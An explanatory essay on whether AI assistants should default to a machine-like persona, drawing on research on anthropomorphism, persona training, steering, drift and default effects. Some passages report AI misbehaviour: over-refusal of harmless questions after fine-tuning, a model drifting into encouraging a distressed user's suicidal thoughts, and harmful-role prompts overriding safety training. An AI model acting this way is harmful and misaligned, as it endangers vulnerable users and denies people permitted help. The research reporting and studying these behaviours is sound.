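# Should human-like AI personas be opt-in? Default effects, trust, reliance and who switches them on

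## What would it mean to make human-likeness opt-in?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Developers give nearly every assistant a persona, meaning a consistent character that shows in its wording, tone and claims about itself. The default persona, which users get if they change no settings, is usually warm, chatty and rather like a person. Some ethicists, columnists and policy groups want assistants to start out plainly machine-like instead. Anyone who wanted the warmer character would have to switch it on, usually after a warning.

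Suppose a user types, "My interview went terribly. I froze on the budget question. Should I email them?" An assistant with the usual persona might answer, "Oh no, I'm so sorry! I hate that this happened to you. I think you should write tonight, thank them, answer the budget question in two sentences, and stop there. I believe in you, and I'll be right here when they reply." An assistant with a machine-like persona might answer, "A bad interview is upsetting, but freezing on a question is often repairable. Write tonight, thank the panel, answer the budget question in two sentences, and stop there. The system can draft the email from your notes."

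Both replies give the same advice, but the first adds human-like cues, features that invite the reader to see a person behind the text, such as the word "I", a claimed emotion, a verb of belief or a promise to stay. A default persona with few or none of these cues is a non-anthropomorphic default, and the setting that brings them back is a human-like mode. The machine-like reply need not be cold, since it can mention that a bad interview hurts without claiming that the software hurts too.

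Users anthropomorphise when they attribute feelings, intentions or a self to something that is not human. This is distinct from the cues themselves. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) treats human-likeness as a property of the machine and anthropomorphism as a perception that people bring to it. Either can occur without the other. People name robot vacuum cleaners that nobody designed to seem human, and a user may read an AI's "I'm so sorry" as mere politeness.

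In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick recounts two essays that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in May 2026 about talking to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, it said it was uncertain whether it had an inner life, then described the conversation as having felt "genuinely engaging". Later, after Claude had responded to the text of his unfinished novel, Dawkins told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He inferred consciousness from a phrase or two of hedged, human-like language. A rule about defaults can restrict such language, but it can't control what users infer from the language that remains.

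In *All Too Human?*, a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of human-like AI, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) separate cues that designers add deliberately, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, from unintended cues that arise because models learn from text in which people describe their own lives and feelings. They count natural language itself as a cue. "Non-anthropomorphic" is therefore a matter of degree, and how far developers can remove the cues, and for how long, is a separate technical question.

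A human-like persona could affect users' trust, reliance and attachment, which are easy to confuse. Trust is the user's belief that the assistant is dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as sending the interview email without checking the advice. It becomes over-reliance when the advice is wrong, for example because the employer had asked candidates not to write. Attachment is an emotional bond, which shows when a user is distressed at losing access or at an update that changes the persona. A person can rate an assistant as less trustworthy and still copy its answers, so evidence about one effect is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

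### What the proposals would require

Human-likeness is currently opt-out, meaning it stays on until the user turns it off, which takes some work. In *How to dehumanize AI chatbots* (December 2026), the technology columnist Mike Elgan gives readers a prompt of about 160 words to paste into any chatbot. Only its last instruction, to use "the system" in place of "I", deals directly with the persona. Most of the others are about accuracy and avoiding flattery, which are separate issues. An assistant can call itself "the system" and still agree with everything a user writes, or be warm and disagree, so a benefit from less flattery is not evidence for a less human-like default.

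The best-known version of the opt-in idea began in psychotherapy, where Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, proposed a "deception mode" for therapy chatbots. According to Elgan's column *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026), such a bot would convey no human-like qualities by default, and users could explicitly turn them on. The idea fits therapy because medicine already has a rule about consent. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog asks whether chatbots should be exempt from consent procedures when vulnerable people will probably come to feel understood by something that does not understand them. According to the review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, some ethicists consider it especially wrong to let a patient with dementia or a psychotic disorder mistake a chatbot for a person.

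Elgan would extend Gray's scheme to every chatbot, by law. Companies would have to present the chatbot as a neutral tool and turn off simulated empathy, humour, personalised tone and any claim that it feels something. They could add a button that restores all of this, but users would have to press it each time they used the chatbot. This makes the plan much stronger than an ordinary default, because users can change most settings once and leave them for years. Elgan wants the button labelled "deception mode" to remind users that the warmth is software. The label is not neutral, and some people who would enjoy a friendlier tone may leave the button alone because of its name.

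Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, has a narrower plan that covers only users under 18. ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* asks Congress to require a default with four components:

1. The chatbot consistently identifies itself as a non-human, automated system.
2. Its tone is informational, without first-person language that seeks closeness.
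3. It expresses no emotions, forms no bonds and makes no promises of loyalty.
4. It omits language that simulates a personality or a social relationship.

Chatbots would still use plain language and help with homework. A verified guardian would control the setting, so unlike in Elgan's opt-in, the person who consents is not the person who will talk to the chatbot. ARI wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to test which styles of reply influence people and to issue guidance. Under a safe harbour, a company whose safety testing satisfied the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, could give minors a personified style from the outset. This is a large exception, because if the biggest companies qualified, most teenagers might never encounter the default.

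Others would make chatbots less human-like for everybody. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that all chatbots can be less anthropomorphic "at least by default" without necessarily losing their function. In her example, a companion app can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes." She does not describe a way for users to switch human-like features on, though "by default" leaves room for one.

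Babel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting designs into four levels. Level 0 systems claim nothing human. Level 1 systems have some human-like features but keep reminding the user that they are machines. Level 2 systems imply that they have aims of their own, as when an exercise coach app tells you it believes in you, and Level 3 systems claim feelings, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the standard for most applications, with Level 3 confined to rare emergencies such as talking someone out of suicide. The designer, not the user, chooses the level to suit the use and has to justify it. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), republished by Philosophy News, also says developers should have to justify any human-like feature beyond what the product needs. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes further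 and calls for more systems that do not converse at all.

These proposals differ on what "machine-like" means, including how they treat the word "I". A Level 1 assistant may use it, as in "Remember, I am just a robot", one of Babel and colleagues' examples. ARI's rule forbids only affiliative first-person language, but its sample replies contain no first-person pronouns at all. Older experiments used still other criteria. In one that *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) catalogues, the human-like agent was called Emma and chatted informally, while its counterpart was called ChatBotX and users started and ended the conversation with commands such as "start" and "quit".

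The public seems to object more to chatbots that claim feelings than to chatbots that are polite. *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports a March 2024 survey of 1,583 UK adults by the British government body now called the AI Security Institute. In it, 61% opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, but 52% saw no problem with a stock phrase like "happy to help". The survey is old for this technology, and respondents who had used chatbots were more relaxed about such phrases. Still, it suggests that a default that removed claimed feelings but kept ordinary courtesy would meet less resistance than one that banned "I".

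### The case for switching it off, and for leaving it on

The main argument for a machine-like default is that human-like cues can raise trust in an assistant without making it any better. Elgan's column describes an experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University, who had 240 adults use a chatbot that delayed its answers by two, nine or 20 seconds, regardless of the question. Participants generally preferred the slower answers because a pause looked like deliberation, though the longest wait frustrated some of them. A delay like this can mislead users even if the chatbot says nothing false. Akbulut and colleagues describe how people who come to trust and bond with an assistant may give up private information, depend on it emotionally or become easier to manipulate.

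Telling users that a chatbot is not human may not be enough. Several US states have considered bills that would require chatbots to disclose this, but Luria argues that most people already know and respond socially anyway. An experiment reported by PsyPost supports her. Participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as a human, and found it more comforting, although most of them suspected it was a chatbot. This weakens the case for relying on disclosure, since suspecting the truth did not cancel the effect. It also makes "deception" a doubtful word for what happened, and casts doubt on the warning in an opt-in scheme, because a user who has read the warning and opted in is in much the same position as those participants.

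However, people like human-like assistants and get something from them. The AI Security Institute itself noted that human-likeness could make AI easier and more enjoyable to use, and so widen access. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, give the example of users who find formal interfaces intimidating. According to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a human-like design in counselling raised patients' satisfaction and their intention to return.

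The loss may be greatest for people in distress. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) want conversational AI treated mainly as a tool, but they quote users who were disappointed by it. One called a scripted mental health app impersonal and "frustratingly dumb". Another, whom a chatbot had turned away at an emotional moment, compared it to losing a last chance to talk to people. The second complaint is about a refusal, not tone, and a well-made machine-like assistant would not have to refuse, but it shows how much the reply can matter to some users.

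The dispute is hard to settle because the social cues that help people use a chatbot also mislead them, a point central to *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026). A meta-analysis by Klein (2025), which Ferrario and colleagues summarise, pooled experiments on text-based agents and found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses. These responses include rapport and good feeling, which defenders of warm assistants value, and trust, which critics worry about. The small average effect gives neither side strong support. If a machine-like default does much good or harm, it will probably be through particular cues or for particular users.

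### Four claims the proposal depends on

The opt-in proposal is a chain of claims about behaviour, and a failure at one link cannot be made good at another.

The first claim is that most users will keep the machine-like persona. ARI appeals to the default effect, in which more people end up with an option when it is the default, and asserts that users of all ages overwhelmingly stick with pre-set configurations. But much of the evidence for default effects comes from other kinds of choice, and users notice a persona in every reply. If most users switched on the first day, the law would only have added one click. None of these proposals uses an active choice, in which the setting stays blank until the user decides.

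Second, the default has to change trust, reliance or attachment among the people who keep it. Removing "I" and "I'm sorry" might change how an assistant comes across without changing what users do with its answers, because fluent, confident prose may be persuasive enough by itself.

The third claim is that people who opt in understand what they are choosing. Elgan argues that a user who presses the button gives informed consent. The APA post, replying to people who compare chatbots with fiction, gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film knows roughly what is coming, knows the monster cannot hurt them, and leaves when it ends. A chatbot adapts to its user, has no set ending, and serves commercial motives the user cannot see. Consent given at the start may not cover what the conversation has become three months later. And if lonely or distressed people press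 the button more often than others, the choice concentrates the most vulnerable users in the riskier setting, whether or not they understood the warning.

Last, total harm has to fall, counting the comfort lost by people who were never at risk and any harm to users who leave for a less careful product. Whether it falls also depends on who switches. Suppose 90 of 100 users keep the machine-like persona, but the ten who switch to the human-like one include eight of the ten users most likely to be hurt. The default would look very successful in the usage figures but would have protected only two of the ten people it was meant for.

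## Can an assistant be made less human-like, and does the change hold?

All four claims assume that developers can build a plainly machine-like assistant and that it will stay machine-like in use. Changing the tone of an assistant's replies is fairly easy. It is harder to maintain the change through a long or emotional conversation, or to stop a user from undoing it with one typed request.

### Why assistants sound human

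Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that this training tends to produce human-like assistants whether or not anyone wants them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue novels, interviews, forum arguments and other human writing. To continue a story well, it needs some representation of what each character wants and believes, so it learns to write as many different characters. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward helpful and accurate replies and discourage harmful ones. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of those characters, the Assistant. When someone types a question to Claude, the model writes the Assistant's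 next line in the dialogue.

Some of the evidence comes from human-like slips that no developer would have asked for. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards expressions of emotion, so they think Claude is probably writing what a person in the Assistant's position would say.

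Anecdotes like these fit other explanations too. Better evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of three open models. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as lawyer and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how far the model is from its usual persona. They also took two models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and shifted their activations towards the assistant end of the axis. The models' descriptions of their own purpose shifted towards supportive human jobs, such as therapist and consultant. This suggests that the Assistant developed from human characters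 already present in the models before post-training.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, states that human-likeness "appears to be the default" and that its writers would not know how to train an assistant without it. This does not rule out the opt-in proposal, because it covers the Assistant's whole apparent psychology, including how it picks up new traits in training, whereas ARI's four components mostly concern wording. The same summary acknowledges that Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational, warm and empathetic, so a company can also train for less warmth.

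Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, put more of the responsibility on post-training. They built a score for human-like tone, HumT, which uses an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

HumT = log [ P(he or she said, then the text) / P(it said, then the text) ]

On the measure of human-like tone that Cheng and colleagues used, "Hello!" scores above zero and a block of computer code scores below. Chatbot replies scored lower than human answers to the same prompts but higher than ordinary web text, so they concluded that the human-like tone comes from post-training rather than web data. The comparison can't quite establish this, because much web text is impersonal, while chatbot replies are part of a conversation, which raises the score by itself. A fairer test would give the same questions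 to one model before and after post-training. Both stages could also contribute, since pretraining could supply the characters and post-training could select a chatty one.

### Taking the cues out of one sentence

*Dehumanizing Machines* has the fullest list of ways to make a reply less human-like. For the study, 350 people in the United States marked what seemed human in a set of 700 short chatbot exchanges and rewrote it. The list has 28 types of edit, drawn from these rewrites and earlier papers. It includes obvious edits, such as removing "I" or an apology, and less obvious ones, such as removing "we", direct advice, expressions of uncertainty and any information the user did not ask for.

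The table applies some of these edits, one after another, to a reply to the user whose interview went badly.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Oh no, I'm so sorry, I totally get it, and I think we should email them tonight! |
| Remove "I" | Oh no, so sorry, totally get it, and think we should email them tonight! |
| Remove sympathy and claimed understanding | Oh no, think we should email them tonight! |
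| Remove the verb of thinking | Oh no, we should email them tonight! |
| Replace "we" with "you" | Oh no, you should email them tonight! |
| Remove the exclamations | You should email them tonight. |
| Remove direct advice | Some candidates email the panel after an interview. |

Removing "I" leaves the sympathy, the claim to understand, the thinking and the shared plan in place. The result reads like a friend's hurried text message and is arguably more human than the original. The advice in the second-to-last row, "You should email them tonight", is plain and still useful, and ARI's components would allow it. The last version is the most machine-like by the inventory's standards, but it no longer tells the user what to do. A rule against "I" alone would therefore achieve little, while enforcing the whole inventory would remove some of the help along with the persona.

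The inventory lists edits that people tried, and the researchers did not test whether each one works. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to chatbot output, only five had checked whether the changes made the text seem less human. Some edits plainly failed. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a "young teenager" from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been a "young AI", which still implies that the software grew up. Participants also had good reason to remove hedges from some replies and add them to others, since "Maybe it's Lusaka" sounds like a person trying to remember a capital city, while a flat statement that one singer is the greatest of her generation sounds like a personal opinion.

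### Four ways to change the replies

The easiest method is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation, such as "Do not claim feelings or use first-person language." It changes the model's input without changing the model itself. Elgan's prompt works similarly. Cheng and colleagues tried several such prompts, and people who compared the results disliked them, calling them "mechanical" or "robotic". The researchers suspect that mentioning human closeness, even to forbid it, makes the model imitate a machine in a stilted way. But they used small open models, and current assistants may well follow style instructions more naturally.

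Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Cheng and colleagues collected 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one, then trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. This took three hours on one graphics processor. The new model, which they call DumT, scored significantly lower on human-like tone than the original. It also scored lower than a control model trained on 500 preferred replies chosen without regard to tone. When people compared the new model with the original on 500 prompts, they preferred the new one on 40% and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. A less human-like tone did not obviously make the replies worse, at least for short answers to general questions.

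The side effects are harder to judge. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two supplied answers, the overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.70, but the control also reached 0.68. Some of the gain may only reflect style. In one set of maths problems, "I" occurs in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can do well there by avoiding "I". On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.49, about what guessing would give, while the control stayed at 0.74. If the model also started refusing such questions more often, that would weaken the case for a machine-like default. These results come from one small model and one benchmark, but a developer would need to check for the same problem.

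Marks and colleagues raise a different worry about fine-tuning. If developers train an assistant to deny having emotions, the model may infer that the Assistant has them and is lying, and a character that lies about one thing may lie about others. This is a prediction from their theory, not an experimental result. If it is right, a developer writing a machine-like persona could reduce the risk by leaving out phrases like "I'm so sorry" rather than having the assistant claim "I feel nothing". For direct questions about emotions, one option they list is a stock reply saying that the matter is unclear and that the developer trained the assistant to give this answer.

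They also point out that AI characters in fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. A developer who trains a model to be more like a machine might accidentally give it some of these characters' traits. They favour writing new examples of well-behaved AI characters and adding them to the training text. A plain, impersonal assistant could be one of these, though it would still be a character.

A third method, steering, changes the model's activations while it is writing. Developers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant, and add it at each step. Steering can make a model claim to be human. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It normally replied that a Chinese laboratory had developed it, but after they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in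 São Paulo. Steering it further produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering a model back towards the Assistant would not make its persona machine-like, however, because the Assistant is itself friendly and close to human professionals. A developer would need a direction for human-like tone. In Llama 3.3 70B, Lu and colleagues found a weaker dimension that looks closer to this, which they tentatively describe as running from passionate to robotic. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so it would have to be done by the company or by researchers working with open models. Some of these researchers have used steering in trials of attachment with human participants.

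The last method leaves the model unchanged and edits its replies before the user sees them, using either fixed rules or a second model. It can catch particular phrases reliably, but the right edit often depends on what a phrase is for. If the interview candidate asks for a draft email, the draft should contain "I" because the candidate will send it, and a filter that deletes the word would ruin it. Some replies also contain several cues at once. *Dehumanizing Machines* counts three separate edits for "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?", and very little would be left afterwards.

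### Does the change last?

A machine-like persona has to hold up across different situations and throughout a conversation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, which is a reason to doubt that the persona would hold across situations. An assistant trained to be impersonal about recipes and spreadsheets might be as warm as before when a user mentions a divorce. In its research on alignment training, Anthropic found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others, or giving it richer descriptions of Claude's character, worked better. Those experiments tested ethical conduct, not tone, but they suggest that a developer should describe the machine-like persona and the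 reasons for it instead of just supplying examples.

Testing only the first reply can also miss many human-like behaviours. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had one model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants. Other models checked the replies for behaviours such as empathy or claims to have a body. For most of the behaviours, over half of the first appearances came in the second turn or later. Once one had appeared, more were likely to follow in the next turn. The behaviours were most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

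The assistants were 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the opening questions invited human-like answers, such as one about a favourite childhood activity. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use in 2026. The pattern still matters for anyone writing a standard, because an assistant could pass a one-question test and begin describing its feelings two replies later.

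Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its intended character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the system prompt makes up less of the text as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on each reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later studies with similar results, including one in which models gradually stopped following users' instructions and returned to their default way of responding.

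Where a persona drifts to depends on how the developer created it. If a company trains a model to be warm and then gives it a machine-like system prompt, any drift back to the default is a drift toward warmth. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* adds that models' tendency to please users may pull them away from personas that break social expectations. An assistant that offers no sympathy to someone in tears breaks a fairly strong expectation. Training the machine-like persona into the model would avoid the drift back to a warm default, but the tendency to please users might still pull the model away from the persona.

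Lu and colleagues tested which topics cause drift by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each topic. All three models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until its replies encouraged suicidal thoughts. If a machine-like persona drifts in the same way, it will be least stable with distressed users, whom its supporters most want to protect.

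Lu and colleagues also tried a remedy, activation capping, which sets a floor on how far the model can move from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures the model's position along that axis, and τ is the floor. If the position is above the floor, the subtracted term is zero and the activation doesn't change. If v has length one, the floor is 5 and the position falls to 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the position back to 5. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. A developer could in principle use a similar floor to keep a model's tone machine-like, but Lu and colleagues did not try that.

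Coding may be safe from persona drift only in shorter sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on transcripts of long programming jobs, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the transcript (replacing earlier material with a summary to save space) did not reliably restore the persona, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. The models were continuing transcripts they had not produced, so drift in their own sessions could be smaller or larger.

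The reminder is encouraging for the proposal because a company could insert one every few turns without retraining the model. However, all of these studies measured drift from ordinary assistants or assigned roles, and a plainly machine-like default could be easier or harder to maintain.

### What one typed request can undo

Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So drift seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on earlier drift. If a conversation turns personal and then returns to a spreadsheet, the usual persona will probably return too. For the same reason, a single message can move the model far from that persona.

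The simplest such message is "Talk like a friend." None of these experiments tested it on an assistant with a machine-like default, but it would very likely work, since post-training rewards models for doing what users ask. The models in *The Assistant Axis* readily took on assigned roles, though they typically still identified themselves as AI when given a professional role such as lawyer or debugger. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned the models a harmful character, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%. These instructions were in the system prompt, which an ordinary user usually can't edit, and newer models may resist them better. Still, if a role description can overcome training against harmful answers, it can probably also overcome a preference for neutral wording.

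A default that a user can override with a typed request is therefore a different policy from a locked setting, which keeps the human-like cues off until someone changes it through an approved route. Elgan's scheme needs a lock. Without one, a user could get the warm persona by asking for it and never see the "deception mode" button or its warning. The company would also record that user as having kept the default, which would make the default look more popular than it was. ARI's plan needs a lock even more, because without one a 15-year-old could get the persona by typing a request, without a guardian changing the setting.

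A company could lock the setting by training the assistant to decline requests for a human-like persona, filtering its replies, or keeping its activations from falling below a set level. Any of these could block uses that few people object to, such as practising a difficult conversation with a pretend boss or writing dialogue for a novel. A less restrictive lock would let the assistant write human-like characters when the user has clearly asked for fiction or practice, but would answer "Talk like a friend" by pointing to the setting and its warning. The company would then have to decide how to handle a user who asks for a story in which a kind friend listens to her describe her day, then returns every evening for another chapter.

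## How strongly do defaults steer choices, and why?

If human-like personas are off by default, any number of users could still turn them on. The opt-in proposal assumes that few will, and the evidence for that comes from research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives.

The default effect is a difference between two shares:

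default effect = share with the option when it is the default − share with the option when it is not

Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 new users, half to start with a machine-like persona and half with a human-like one. A month later, 700 of the 1,000 users who started with the machine-like persona still have it, and 100 of the 1,000 who started with the human-like one have switched to the machine-like one. The default effect is 70% − 10%, or 60 percentage points. The 70% would overstate the default's effect, because about 100 of those 700 users would have chosen the machine-like persona anyway. A company that changed the default for everyone at once would see the 70% but would not have the 10% to compare it with.

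### Organ donors on paper and in hospital

In the best-known study of defaults, from 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one mouse click. Willingness to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The last figure suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default held some of them back. Similarly, if assistants are machine-like by default, some users who would like a warmer one might never get round to asking for it.

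Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the opt-in countries, between 4% of people (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) counted as consenting. In the opt-out countries, the range was from 86% (Sweden) to over 99.9% (Austria). The Netherlands, with a population of under 16 million, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the consent rate did not change. However, "consent" meant signing up in the opt-in countries and only not objecting in the opt-out countries, where some people may never have thought about donating.

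The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After controlling for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out law raised deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. An earlier analysis that included more of Eastern Europe put the rise at 56%. Families can overrule a donor's recorded wishes, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and some organs match no recipient. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats opt-out laws as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health care needed to recover and transplant organs.

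The same gap could appear with chatbots. A default could shift the share of users on the machine-like setting (the equivalent of the consent rate) by 60 points while hardly changing their trust, reliance or attachment (the equivalent of transplants).

### The average effect and its spread

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled the studies they could find, up to May 2017, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. These gave 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which counts as medium-sized. A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

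An effect of 27 points is large for such a simple change, but it may not be enough for the opt-in proposal. If 10% of users would pick a machine-like persona under today's defaults, adding 27 points would bring the share to 37%, far below the overwhelming majority that ARI asserts stick with pre-set configurations. This calculation is rough because the size of the effect may vary with the starting share, but it shows why a strong default effect does not guarantee that most people keep the default.

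Results also vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. About 98% of the variation between results reflected something other than sampling chance. Even the same default can have effects of very different sizes. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the organ-donation default on 11 pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten of them, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. The paper also describes a default that backfired, in which patients who received a letter with a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own.

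Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on choices about consumer products and smaller effects on environmental choices. They speculate that people have weaker preferences about products. If they are right, whether this finding supports the opt-in proposal depends mainly on how much users care about an assistant's tone, rather than on a chatbot being a consumer product.

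### Three reasons people keep a default

Keeping a default saves effort, since there is no form to fill in and no decision to make. Johnson and Goldstein thought this helped explain why the gap between countries was wider than the gap in their experiment, where changing the answer took a click. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools studies of six kinds of changes that make a choice easier or harder. Those that worked through effort had the largest average effect, at d = 0.52. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no link between the effort of switching and the strength of a default. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because two coders estimated the effort from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied it much.

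The effort of switching on a chatbot persona depends almost entirely on how the switch works. If a user can type "Talk like a friend" and get the warmer persona, keeping the default saves a few seconds. ARI's verified guardian would be a much bigger obstacle. Chile made a similar change for people who did not want to be organ donors, who at first only had to tick a box when renewing an identity card but later needed a notarised statement. Elgan's button falls in between, because one press is easy but the default returns at every use. Someone who presses it every morning may soon do so without reading the label.

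People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. In Jachimowicz and colleagues' review, coders rated how strongly each default implied advice, from 0 to 2, and the effect size (d) was 0.32 higher for each extra point. The review also cites evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them.

Users may not see a plain tone with no explanation as advice, and could take it for the way the product works. The "deception mode" label is obviously advice, but its effect depends on whether users trust the source. Those who think a regulator is being overcautious may press the button at once. If a trial introduced the label and the default together, researchers could not tell which one had kept people on the machine-like setting. They would also need a group that began with the human-like persona and saw the same label.

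The third reason is ownership: people come to treat the option they already have as theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, tested this with lottery tickets at the University of St Andrews. Students chose between a safer lottery and a riskier one with the same average payout and a higher top prize, alongside a third lottery that was clearly worse than the safer one. Of those who began with nothing, 45% picked the riskier lottery. Of those who already held a ticket for it, 61% kept it. The groups were small (78 and 59 students), and the difference was borderline significant. Among students who started with the ticket, only one mentioned convenience, while 68% of those who gave a usable reason cited the larger prize or said they liked risk. They had apparently thought about the choice and found reasons to prefer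 what they held.

Economists often model people's tendency to keep a default by giving losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a user values an assistant's warmth at 5 and its plainness at 4, and counts losses double. If she starts with the plain persona, switching gains her 5 but loses her 4, which counts as 8, so she stays. If she starts with the warm one, switching gains her 4 but loses her 5, which counts as 10, so she stays again. Without the extra weight on losses, she would choose the warm persona whichever one she started with.

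Ownership could work against the proposal at first. Nearly all existing users have a warm assistant, so a machine-like default would take away something they are used to and give them a reason to switch back. A child using an assistant for the first time would have no such loss. The default might therefore have a large effect on new users and a small one on existing users, so a trial that recruited only one group would be a poor guide to the other.

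### How much survives correction for publication bias?

Journals tend to publish striking results, and researchers often don't write up disappointing ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. This problem set off a dispute in 2022 about nudges of all kinds. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of how results go missing, and got an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

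These corrections are less informative about defaults than the titles suggest. Mertens and colleagues had grouped defaults with other changes to "decision structure", such as moving a dish to the front of a buffet, and Maier and colleagues corrected the average for the whole group without giving a separate figure for defaults. Their correction cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and left the evidence almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their doubts about nudges, but they cited Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis as evidence, so this is not independent support.

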